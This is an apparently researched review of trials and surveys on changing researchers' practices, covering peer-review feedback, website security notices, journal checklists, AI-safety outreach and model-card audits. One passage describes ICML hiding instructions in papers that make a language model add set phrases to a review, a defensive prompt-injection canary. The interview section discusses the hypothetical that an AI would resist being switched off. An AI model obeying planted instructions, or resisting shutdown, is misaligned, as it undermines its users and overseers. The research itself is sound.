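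The researchers randomly split the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. This put 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews in the feedback group. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these reviews, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the organisers could see. One reviewer asked how a method performed on the language model Llama. After reading in the feedback that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions.

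Reviewers updated 5,031 of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback (26.6%), compared with 2,103 of the 22,364 in the control group (9.4%). That gap of 17 percentage points excludes 3,521 reviews assigned to feedback that never received any, usually because the system found nothing to improve. These reviews were probably better than average, so excluding them makes the two groups less comparable.

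The intention-to-treat effect includes them. If reviewers updated at least 5,031 of the 22,467 assigned reviews, the rate is at least 22.4% and the effect is at least 13 points. If they updated the 3,521 as often as control-group reviews, the effect would be about 14.5 points. Both figures are well above the median of 2.7 points for feedback to doctors, but making any edit to a review is a much less demanding outcome than treating a patient as a guideline recommends.

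The edits were small on average. Reviews grew by 21 words in the feedback group and 7 in the control group, so the feedback added 14 words. Thakkar and colleagues report 80 words in their abstract, but that is the average growth among reviews that were updated after feedback, and the reviewers who updated them may have been more conscientious to begin with.

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. These reviews came from people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, whereas a language model judged that reviewers across the whole trial adopted fewer than a fifth. The test therefore shows that the suggestions could improve a review, but not how much the average review improved.

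Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals to reviews in the feedback group, perhaps because clearer criticism is easier to answer. The feedback had no significant effect on whether papers were accepted. Because the control group received no message, the trial does not show how much of the effect came from the content of the suggestions. Any message that prompted reviewers to reopen their reviews might have led to some edits.

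### Unsolicited feedback to authors

A similar intervention had a far smaller effect when it came from strangers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied papers posted on arXiv, a website where researchers share work that is often not yet peer reviewed. They randomly selected half of the papers and emailed their authors a private link to an AI-written review, alternative titles and grammar corrections. The other authors received nothing. The analysis covered 31,020 papers from 150 fields, so the results are not specific to AI researchers.

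Over the next month, authors posted 0.044 revised versions per paper in the feedback group and 0.039 in the control group. The difference of 0.005 is statistically significant, but it amounts to one extra revision per 200 papers, or about 78 among the 15,542 papers in the feedback group. The headline figure of 12.55% expresses this difference as a relative increase.

Timing may explain much of the contrast with ICLR. ICLR's reviewers received suggestions an hour after finishing a review, while they could still edit it on the same website. The emails arrived one to five months after authors had posted their papers, and revising meant preparing and uploading a new version. ICLR also had a standing with its reviewers that the senders of an unexpected email lacked. Neither trial varied any of these conditions, so it is unclear which mattered most.

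As at ICLR, the control group received no message, so the email may have worked partly as a reminder. Wang and colleagues argue that authors engaged with the content, because the feedback group made somewhat more substantive revisions and later used AI more in their writing. The evidence on revisions is exploratory. Among authors who had previously used AI little, a detection program estimated that AI had written 15.0% of the text in the feedback group's later abstracts and 14.2% in the control group's. But an email containing AI feedback also advertises AI tools, which could increase their use regardless of the feedback's quality.

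Outreach on AI safety would often need to reach senior researchers, who decide what a group works on. The emails had no significant effect on authors with long careers (p = 0.28) or a high h-index (p = 0.31), a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. Revisions rose significantly among less senior authors, by 18.9% for those with shorter careers and 20.2% for those with a lower h-index. The non-significant results don't establish that senior researchers ignore this kind of email.

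These results don't establish that. Suppose, for illustration, that the email produced 0.007 extra revisions per paper among junior authors and 0.003 among senior ones, and that each estimate had a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.003. The junior result would be significant (p = 0.02) and the senior result would not (p = 0.32). But the question is whether the two effects differ, and the difference of 0.004 has a larger standard error, because chance affects both estimates:

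√(0.003² + 0.003²) ≈ 0.0042

The difference is smaller than its standard error (p = 0.35), so chance could easily have produced it. Wang and colleagues report no test of this difference in their main text. The difference by language looks more likely to be real, because the estimated effect was almost exactly zero for papers with an author in an English-speaking country (p = 0.98). It still needs the same test.

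### A rule on AI use in reviewing

The third trial tested a rule that the organisers could enforce. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received 24,661 papers. The conference ran two policies side by side. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

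About half of the reviewers said they would accept either policy. The researchers took reviewers from this group whose assigned papers also allowed AI use, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The conference's website displayed each reviewer's policy and repeated it beside every paper.

To measure compliance, the researchers ran 500 reviews from each group through a program that detects AI-written text. It classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore changed some reviewers' behaviour, raising the share classified as human-written by about 13 percentage points, but roughly half of the reviews under a total ban still appeared to be at least partly AI-written. Detection errors make those shares uncertain, but they probably affect both groups similarly, so the gap between the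 groups is more reliable.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one prohibited use. The survey excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught, and people who broke the rules may have been less willing to answer. That could explain why the survey suggests less rule-breaking under the ban than the detector does, much as clinicians overstate how often they follow guidelines. Reviewers who admitted to questionable use often blamed their workload, lack of time or uncertainty about the rules.

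The conference also hid instructions in the papers telling a language model to include two particular phrases in any review it wrote. This caught about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers responsible. The method could catch only people who gave the whole paper to a model and copied the result, so it probably missed most violations.

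The choice of policy made almost no difference to papers' chances of acceptance. The researchers had also moved 1,686 randomly chosen papers from the permissive policy to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of these and 26.5% of the papers left under the permissive policy, and average scores were nearly identical. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer. These results don't rule out an effect of AI use on reviewing, because many reviewers used AI under both policies, and papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were subject to the ban.

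### Notices about security and privacy faults

Fixing a website is closer to a safety practice than editing a review is, because the fault can harm other people. Researchers can also scan the site to check whether the owner has fixed it, instead of relying on self-report.

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial involving 4,754 German websites, found through the German Wikipedia and rankings of popular sites. The sites used Google Analytics, a service for tracking visitors, without a setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before storing them. A German court had ruled that leaving the setting off broke data protection law. The researchers randomly assigned the sites' owners to receive a notice or to a control group, and varied the sender, the reason given, and whether the notice came by letter or email. The table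 shows how many owners had fixed the fault about a month later.

| What varied | Version | Owners who fixed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Letter | 44.4% |
| | Email | 33.7% |
| Sender | University law group | 45.0% |
| | Private citizen | 40.1% |
| | University computer science group | 38.6% |
| Reason given | Breach of the law, with possible fines | 49.9% |
| | Breach of the law | 43.4% |
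| | Harm to visitors' privacy | 30.4% |
| No notice (control) | | 7.0% |

Even the weakest combination, an email from computer scientists about privacy, led 18% of owners to fix the fault. The strongest, a letter from the law group that mentioned fines, led 61% to fix it. The reason given mattered more than the sender. Among senders, only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was significant.

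Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients consider whether the sender could impose consequences. That would fit Medicare's letters about quetiapine, which mentioned a review of the doctor's prescribing. It would also explain why three earlier trials, which compared senders such as a university, an anti-malware organisation and Google, found little difference between them. It is harder to explain why owners acted on the private citizen's notices about as often as on the computer scientists', even though they rated the private citizen's the least trustworthy of the three senders'. Perhaps they feared a lawsuit, though the researchers did not ask.

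Although letters had been more effective, 84.8% of the owners who answered the follow-up survey said they would prefer to receive future notices by email, and 28.2% by letter (they could choose more than one).

Notices can work without a legal threat. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, notified German website operators who had accidentally exposed information such as server settings or copies of databases. The trial covered 1,359 operators including controls, and the notices mentioned neither the law nor fines. Within a month, 59.0% of operators sent a letter had fixed everything, compared with 40.0% of those sent an email and 4.3% of the control group. The repair was usually simple, such as deleting a file.

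Half of the planned versions also described how an attacker could exploit the fault. The description made almost no difference in emails, but in letters it reduced the share of operators who fixed the fault from 64.3% to 51.9%. The researchers suggest that it may have seemed like pressure or made the risk look less serious than a plain warning did, but neither explains why the effect appeared only in letters. Doctors in Ontario had likewise not responded to an emphasis on the harms of antibiotics.

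Other campaigns achieved much less. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016) notified thousands of organisations about faults that included exposed industrial control systems. Sending a detailed message directly to the network's registered contact worked better than going through national security agencies, but most recipients still did nothing. The German researchers had looked up each site's address by hand in the legal notice that German websites must carry. Earlier campaigns had often used public registries or standard addresses, and in some of them more than half the emails bounced. Some of the difference in results between campaigns therefore comes from how many people the message reached.

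The evidence on reminders conflicts. In the Google Analytics trial, 29.7% of the sites still at fault after the first notice complied after a second, compared with about 2% of the control group in the weeks after the reminders. But the researchers reminded everyone who had not yet complied, so they could not tell how many would have complied late without a reminder. Li and colleagues found that repeat notices made no difference.

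Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5% of the compliant Google Analytics sites had the fault again. Like stopping a long-term prescription, fixing the fault took a single action, which lasted unless somebody undid it.

Many of these website owners were not technical experts. In the survey, 19.5% had not known that their site used Google Analytics, and 31% of those who fixed the problem had asked an outside contractor to do it. The trials therefore give good evidence about how people respond when they learn of a fault they had overlooked, but an AI developer who has considered a safeguard and decided against it may respond differently.

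### Checklists and badges for scientists

Journals have tried to change how scientists report their work without contacting them personally. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a checklist for animal experiments, in which the journal *PLOS ONE* took part in 2015. The trial covered 1,689 manuscripts. In the intervention group, the journal asked authors to complete the checklist before peer review and give the page on which they had reported each item. Most did, but nobody compared their answers with the manuscripts.

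None of the accepted manuscripts in either group reported everything on the checklist, but that was a very demanding standard. If each of the 38 items appeared in 90% of papers, independently of the others, fewer than 2% of papers would include them all. The results for individual items are more informative, and only one improved significantly. Reporting of how the animals were kept rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. Reporting of items that help readers judge whether a result is biased, such as random assignment and sample-size calculations, did not improve significantly.

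Hair and colleagues also cite a non-randomised study of ten *Nature* journals that made a different checklist compulsory when authors revised their papers. Reporting improved significantly compared with other journals. Authors may take a checklist more seriously when an editor is about to decide on their paper, but the two checklists also differed. Model cards could have the same problem, because developers also complete them themselves.

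Some journals reward scientists for a practice by putting a badge on their published papers. Badges became popular after *Psychological Science* introduced them in 2014. *Badges to Acknowledge Open Practices* found that fewer than 3% of the journal's articles reported open data before the badges, and 39% did in the first half of 2015. The rate did not change at comparison journals. But *Badges for sharing data and code at Biostatistics* notes a criticism that *Psychological Science* introduced four other measures in the same year, any of which might have contributed to the increase. At *Biostatistics*, badges had no detectable effect on how often authors shared their code.

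The randomised evidence is discouraging. *Did awarding badges increase data sharing in BMJ Open?* describes its trial as the first randomised test of badges. According to the review *Incentivising research data sharing*, the badges did not motivate researchers to share their data, and sharing was rare in both groups. The result might not apply to psychology, because medical researchers often hold confidential patient records that a badge would not persuade them to release. However, the study with the most impressive result was not randomised.

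### What technical experts respond to

Telling people about a specific fault in their own work had larger effects than giving them a general standard to meet. Letters about Google Analytics raised the share of owners who fixed their sites within a month of the first notice by about 37 percentage points. Feedback at ICLR raised the share of updated reviews by at least 13 percentage points. With the *PLOS ONE* checklist, authors had to find their own omissions, and reporting did not significantly improve on 37 of the 38 items.

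Specific feedback is not enough, though, because the arXiv emails were also about the recipient's own paper. They offered a whole review, with no single fault to correct and no obvious consequence for ignoring it. The website owners could often do what was asked in minutes, and the ICLR reviewers only had to edit a few sentences. Because the trials also involved different people, the amount of work is only a plausible explanation for the different results.

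AI safety practices also vary in how much work they take. Adding a known failure to a model card takes about as much work as the tasks in the successful trials. Evaluating a model for misuse can take far longer, and a researcher may also need an employer's permission to publish the results. None of these trials asked technical experts to do that much work. At ICML, reviewers only had to avoid using a tool, but many broke the rule when they were short of time.

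## Surveys of AI researchers and records of outreach to them

The trials on researchers and website owners asked for small, specific changes. People who worry about AI have usually been more ambitious, trying to convince researchers that advanced AI could be catastrophic or to recruit them into AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Researchers could come to fear AI without changing how they work, and could have other reasons to start testing models for misuse. Evidence about changing beliefs or recruiting specialists is therefore a poor guide to whether outreach can change how researchers outside AI safety work.

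### What AI researchers worry about

Few AI researchers name human extinction as their main worry. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what is probably the largest survey of the profession's opinions. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv, the site used in the email experiment, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents what single thing worried them most about AI, and 3,718 answered in their own words. The table shows some of the categories the team sorted these answers into.

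| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use by people who intend harm | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The figure for existential risk is low partly because of how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They put alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and loss of human agency (1.0%) in separate categories. Together with existential risk, these total 12.0%, more than any single category in the table. The share of people who raised any of these worries is probably a little smaller, because one answer could count in up to three categories. But the various kinds of bad use total nearly 25%, so they remain the more common worry.

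Asking for one main worry also leaves out a person's other concerns. An earlier survey of 2,778 researchers included a direct question about extinction and led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the survey may have been biased towards alarm, and O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the survey's framing. The two results are compatible, though, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation.

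O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for the newer survey, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in the analysis were 4.3% of those invited, and they may care more about AI's effects on society than those who ignored the invitation. The questionnaire was in English only, and 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so people at the companies that build the most powerful models had little weight in the results.

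The answers are also more than two years old. In a more recent survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of experts surveyed for a 2025 Pew Research Center report. Opinion may have become less favourable, but the gap could also be due to the surveys questioning different groups of people.

### Whether arguments change their beliefs

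Many AI researchers don't know the ideas behind the concern that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It received 111 responses. A third of respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. The same was true of 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Field's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

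People who knew the idea were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, in which case explaining the ideas would reduce it. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). About 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, who generally know the term and take the risk seriously, and including them could by itself produce much of this weak correlation. People who are already worried may also be more likely to read about safety.

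Field tested persuasion more directly by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short passages. Three were warnings, one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell explaining the alignment problem, one by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner describing a dramatic near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article on AI that did not mention catastrophe. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

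Participants' views moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the different passages had similar effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also more like the brochures that achieved little with doctors than like a visit.

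Months of discussion changed few views in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. About half of the 169 participants were specialists in subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and the rest were "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them with others of their own type. The organisers then merged groups of specialists with groups of superforecasters, who debated and forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

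The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers paid participants for persuading others, but few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because nobody would soon find out who was right about the distant future. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. This pattern would also appear if those people expected the danger to arrive late.

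In comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, some participants blamed the format. They described debating in writing with largely anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a second attempt that dealt with some of these problems. In April and May 2023, the project brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

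The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

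Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, but they expected to change their minds if tests showed that AI systems could do dangerous things, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analysed arguments about AI on a popular podcast, also found that the two sides differ mainly over causes and predictions, and less over moral values. An outreach programme would therefore probably do better to show these sceptics test results than to give them more theoretical arguments.

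Experts sometimes change their views when they can test their disagreement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with an opponent. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scholars and their opponents had run studies that showed when each side's theory held.

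Nobody can run such a study on what AI will have done by 2100, and neither side has yet proved more accurate in short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 tournament questions settled by the middle of 2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

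These projects are a hard test of persuasion. An institute employee commented that most of the tournament's specialists had already formed considered views, and the organisers of the second project chose people because they disagreed strongly. An AI researcher who has never thought much about the subject may be easier to influence.

### Interviews with 97 researchers in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Gates found 92 of them through papers submitted to two major conferences the year before. Many were early in their careers, and 38 were doctoral students. Three quarters of the 97 had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

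Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked what excited and worried the researcher about AI, and then presented two arguments, using the example of an AI system that runs a company. The first was that a highly intelligent system would fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this would be dangerous. Someone who told the system to maximise profit without exploiting anyone would struggle to express "exploiting" in mathematical terms. The second was that such a system would have a reason to stop people switching it off, because it could not reach its goal once off.

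Of the 97 interviewees, 55 said at some point that the first argument was valid, and 55 said so of the second. Those who disagreed with the first argument often said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that companies would test systems before releasing them, or that nobody would set such a poorly designed goal. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either. The most common objections to the second argument were that developers would not give a system a goal with that side effect, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, which was also the main concern in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey two years later.

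Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees five to six months later, and 82 (95%) replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action at work. Few outreach projects get such a high response rate, which makes selective response less of a problem here than in most surveys of AI researchers.

The answers are still hard to interpret. Gates did not ask whether people had become more or less concerned. About 45% of those who had accepted the first argument reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, compared with about 60% of the others, so some of those effects may not have been the ones Gates hoped for. "New action" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a project. The interviewees were also reporting to the person who had interviewed them, and nobody checked what they had done. Given how far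 clinicians overstate their adherence to guidelines, the 15% figure is more likely too high than too low.

Interest expressed during the interview did not predict action. Thirteen people had said they might work on alignment, usually if they could learn more or find a suitable research question. Eleven of them answered the later email, and none reported doing anything new. If they had been as likely to act as everyone else, this would still happen by chance about one time in six, so it doesn't prove that such interest is worthless. But a programme that counted expressions of interest as successes would have missed everyone who reported acting.

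These interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before the release of ChatGPT. Of the interviewees, 22% thought that AI able to do all human jobs would never exist, usually because they could not see how the methods of the day would lead to it. That objection is probably harder to defend now. The objections about testing and oversight depend less on how capable AI is, so a visitor would still need good answers to them.

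### Arkose's calls to experienced researchers

Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that used similar conversations to recruit experienced machine-learning researchers and engineers into AI safety. Its staff spoke to 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The average call lasted 37 minutes, and 96% of them had only one call.

In some ways a call resembled a detailing visit. The caller explained the risks, described safety research close to the person's own field, and suggested specific next steps, such as a job, a grant or an expert to talk to. With professors, the caller often discussed open funding and emphasised that safety was a serious subject they could publish on at top conferences. But while a detailer asks a doctor to choose a different drug for the next suitable patient, Arkose was asking people to change the direction of their research, which it admitted was difficult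 in mid-career.

Arkose emailed 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3% responded, whereas about nine in ten doctors in the Harvard trial accepted a visit. The emails led to 179 of the 311 calls. Most of the other people came through referrals or applied on their own, and they tended to know more about AI safety already. In its last funding appeal, Arkose estimated that 46% of those it had reached by email had no previous knowledge of the subject. The emails therefore reached newcomers, but only the few willing to discuss AI risk with a stranger.

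That group may be small. Arkose reported in an earlier funding application that the response rate fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after a new director took over. It gave two likely reasons. It had already emailed the people it thought most likely to be interested, and the new director, who was in Britain, shared fewer working hours with researchers in the United States. If the first reason is right, a larger programme would have got even fewer replies per email.

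Arkose's best-known result is that 78% of people said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. However, only 52% gave feedback. If everyone else was unaffected, the share falls to

0.52 × 0.78 ≈ 0.41

or about 126 of the 311 people. Some of those who did not reply may have benefited, so the real share could be higher. But there are also reasons to think it was lower. Arkose had no control group, and some of the people who came through referrals or applied themselves would have become more involved anyway. People may also be generous about someone who has just given them free advice. Most importantly, they answered immediately after the call, before they had time to do anything differently, so their answers were predictions about their own behaviour.

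The predicted effect was modest. When Arkose applied for funding earlier, 115 people had given feedback, and the most common answer, from 42 of them, was that the call had saved them one to three months. Two people had made most of the calls by then, and similar shares of their participants reported a benefit (79% and 76%), so the result doesn't seem to depend on one gifted caller.

There is much less evidence about what people did later. At the time of the same application, Arkose had spoken to 223 people, many of them too recently to have been sent the form that followed six months after a call. Twelve people had answered it. Five of them had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research that they would not otherwise have done. That research could make the calls worthwhile if it was valuable, but the people who answered after six months were probably those for whom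 the call had mattered most.

Arkose put the total cost at about $1,000 per call, including its website and other support. If 41% of the people called became involved sooner, typically by one to three months, the cost was roughly $2,400 for each of them. An outreach visit to a doctor in Pennsylvania cost about $385. Persuading a professor to take up safety research could be worth far more than changing a few prescriptions, but without a control group nobody knows how many professors the calls persuaded.

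Arkose closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and several said it was close to meeting their standard. Most of the funders gave little or no explanation, so the closure is weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

When a reader asked why funders had not been convinced, Arkose guessed they might fear that poor outreach would put senior researchers off AI safety. In the earlier application, Arkose said it put the quality of calls ahead of rapid growth, partly to avoid making the field look junior or inexpert. It also acknowledged that a few people had found their calls unhelpful. Arkose published nothing on whether the people who ignored its emails thought worse of AI safety afterwards, so the size of this risk is unknown. Even a slight bad impression could matter, because Arkose invited more than 40 people for every one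 who responded (a response rate of 2.3%).

### The growth of safety research

Far more researchers now publish on AI safety than any outreach programme has spoken to. In 2019, 9 of the 2,701 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) were about safety, or 0.3%. In 2026, 999 of 11,979 were, or 8.3%, counting only ICML and ICLR because the NeurIPS papers were not yet available. A language model classified every accepted paper from its title and abstract. The exact shares are uncertain because the line between safety and neighbouring subjects, such as fairness or the reliability of a model's answers, is blurred, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise.

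The cause of the rise is much less clear. Organisations that specialise in AI safety, or their funders, had links to 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 but only 150 of the 954 whose full text was available in 2026 (16%). Most of the growth therefore came from researchers with no visible connection to them. Outreach may have influenced some of these researchers indirectly. However, the largest one-year jump, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024, soon after chatbots became widely used products. Companies also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions and are hard to misuse. Some researchers may have started to call the same work safety research once the label became popular.

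The count also covers only what papers are about. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest subject, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019. Only 55 were mainly about testing for dangerous capabilities. More than nine in ten papers in 2026 were not about safety, and the count does not show whether the researchers who wrote them tested their own models for misuse or described known failures. Safety research could therefore keep growing without other researchers changing their habits.

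### Researchers who stay in other fields

No outreach project described here counted safety practices before and after its outreach, but the surveys at least suggest how researchers might respond if asked to adopt one. Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. In Field's survey, only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

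Researchers can favour precautions without expecting a catastrophe. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both statements. One sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's second project similarly argued that the policy response to a 1% chance of disaster should be the same as to a 25% chance. An educator who wants a research group to test its models may not need to convince its members first that AI is likely to cause extinction.

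Some practices would be easier to promote than others. Nearly a quarter of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents named some form of bad use or overuse as their main worry, so a request to test for misuse would address a concern that many researchers already have. But most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, so a request to restrict who can download a model's weights would probably meet more resistance. The survey did not define "open source", however, and respondents may have understood it in different ways.

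Favourable attitudes may not change practice, as the Canadian statement on caesareans showed. The respondents were also mostly academics, and those in companies were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI.

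## Observed changes in practice at AI developers

Surveys show what AI researchers think about safety practices, and the documents they publish with their models show some of what they do. Several groups have audited those documents. One group has also scored the major developers three times and sent each company its results. Some developers changed their practices afterwards, but the group didn't choose at random which companies to score, so the changes could have had other causes.

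### How many model cards report a safety evaluation

Nearly every popular model now has a model card, but neither of the latest audits counted how many cards report a real safety evaluation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. In January 2026, 99.6% of them had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Much of the analysis counted safety keywords, a method that can't distinguish a test from a warning. Many safety sections contained only a general disclaimer, for example that the model may generate harmful content, and described no testing.

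*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) graded 100 Hugging Face model cards on whether they covered each subject in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% covered the model's architecture and performance. About 65% at least mentioned safety evaluation, but few described one in depth. The share with a real safety evaluation was therefore below 65% in this sample, and probably far below.

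*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives a firmer figure for large companies. It found that 4 of 13 had evaluated the risks of their flagship model before release and published the results when they released it. Twelve of the 13 had done this for the model's capabilities. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation. Five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks. The index covered the companies' flagship models in 2025, so its figures may not describe current releases.

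A programme to raise these rates would do better to approach developers than to work through a list of popular models. Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered, while cards from the same developer tended to be similar. Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so a change to that company's usual card could improve 96 of the 500 cards.

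A company's rating also depends on the measure used. Mamirov and colleagues had language models score the documentation of 50 models and put xAI among the best companies, at about 80%. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. Safety evaluations and severe risks make up 45% of the first scale, while the second also covers training data, computing power and how people use the model. An outreach programme that chose its measure after seeing the results could make the same company look like a success or a failure.

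Comparisons over time can also mislead when they cover different sets of models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found that 43% had a card, and that 17.4% of those cards had a section on limitations. The later figure of 99.6% covers only the most popular models, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. In 2022, models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

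### Scoring companies and sending them the results

The Foundation Model Transparency Index resembles audit and feedback without a control group. Researchers, mostly at American universities, ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as whether it reports the computing power used in training. They send each company a draft of its score, consider its objections and publish the final score. Unlike most feedback to doctors, the scores are public, so customers, journalists and politicians can also put pressure on a company.

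*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) relied on information the researchers could find themselves. For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit their own reports.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies for 7, the researchers for 6 |
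| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 100, of which 9 were unchanged |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

In 2024, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions, which added 14.2 points to the average score. This accounted for about two thirds of the 21-point increase, so the rise did not come only from researchers finding more. All eight companies that were scored in both years improved, though OpenAI gained only 1 point while the Israeli company AI21 Labs gained 50.

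Asking companies for a report probably mattered more than having scored them in 2023. The eight companies scored that year averaged about 58 in 2024, and so did the six newcomers. If the first round of feedback had caused most of the improvement, the newcomers should have scored lower. However, the newcomers could have read the 2023 results. Five of the 19 companies approached also did not submit a report, so companies that were reluctant to disclose information may be missing from the comparison.

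Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier case in which companies new to the audit did lag behind. In 2018, an audit showed that face recognition systems from three companies made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. A follow-up a year later found that all three companies had reduced the gaps considerably, while two systems that the first audit had not covered had gaps about as large as those first found in the original three. This is better evidence that an audit can change a product, because it includes companies that the first audit left out. But there were only two of them, and they were not chosen at random.

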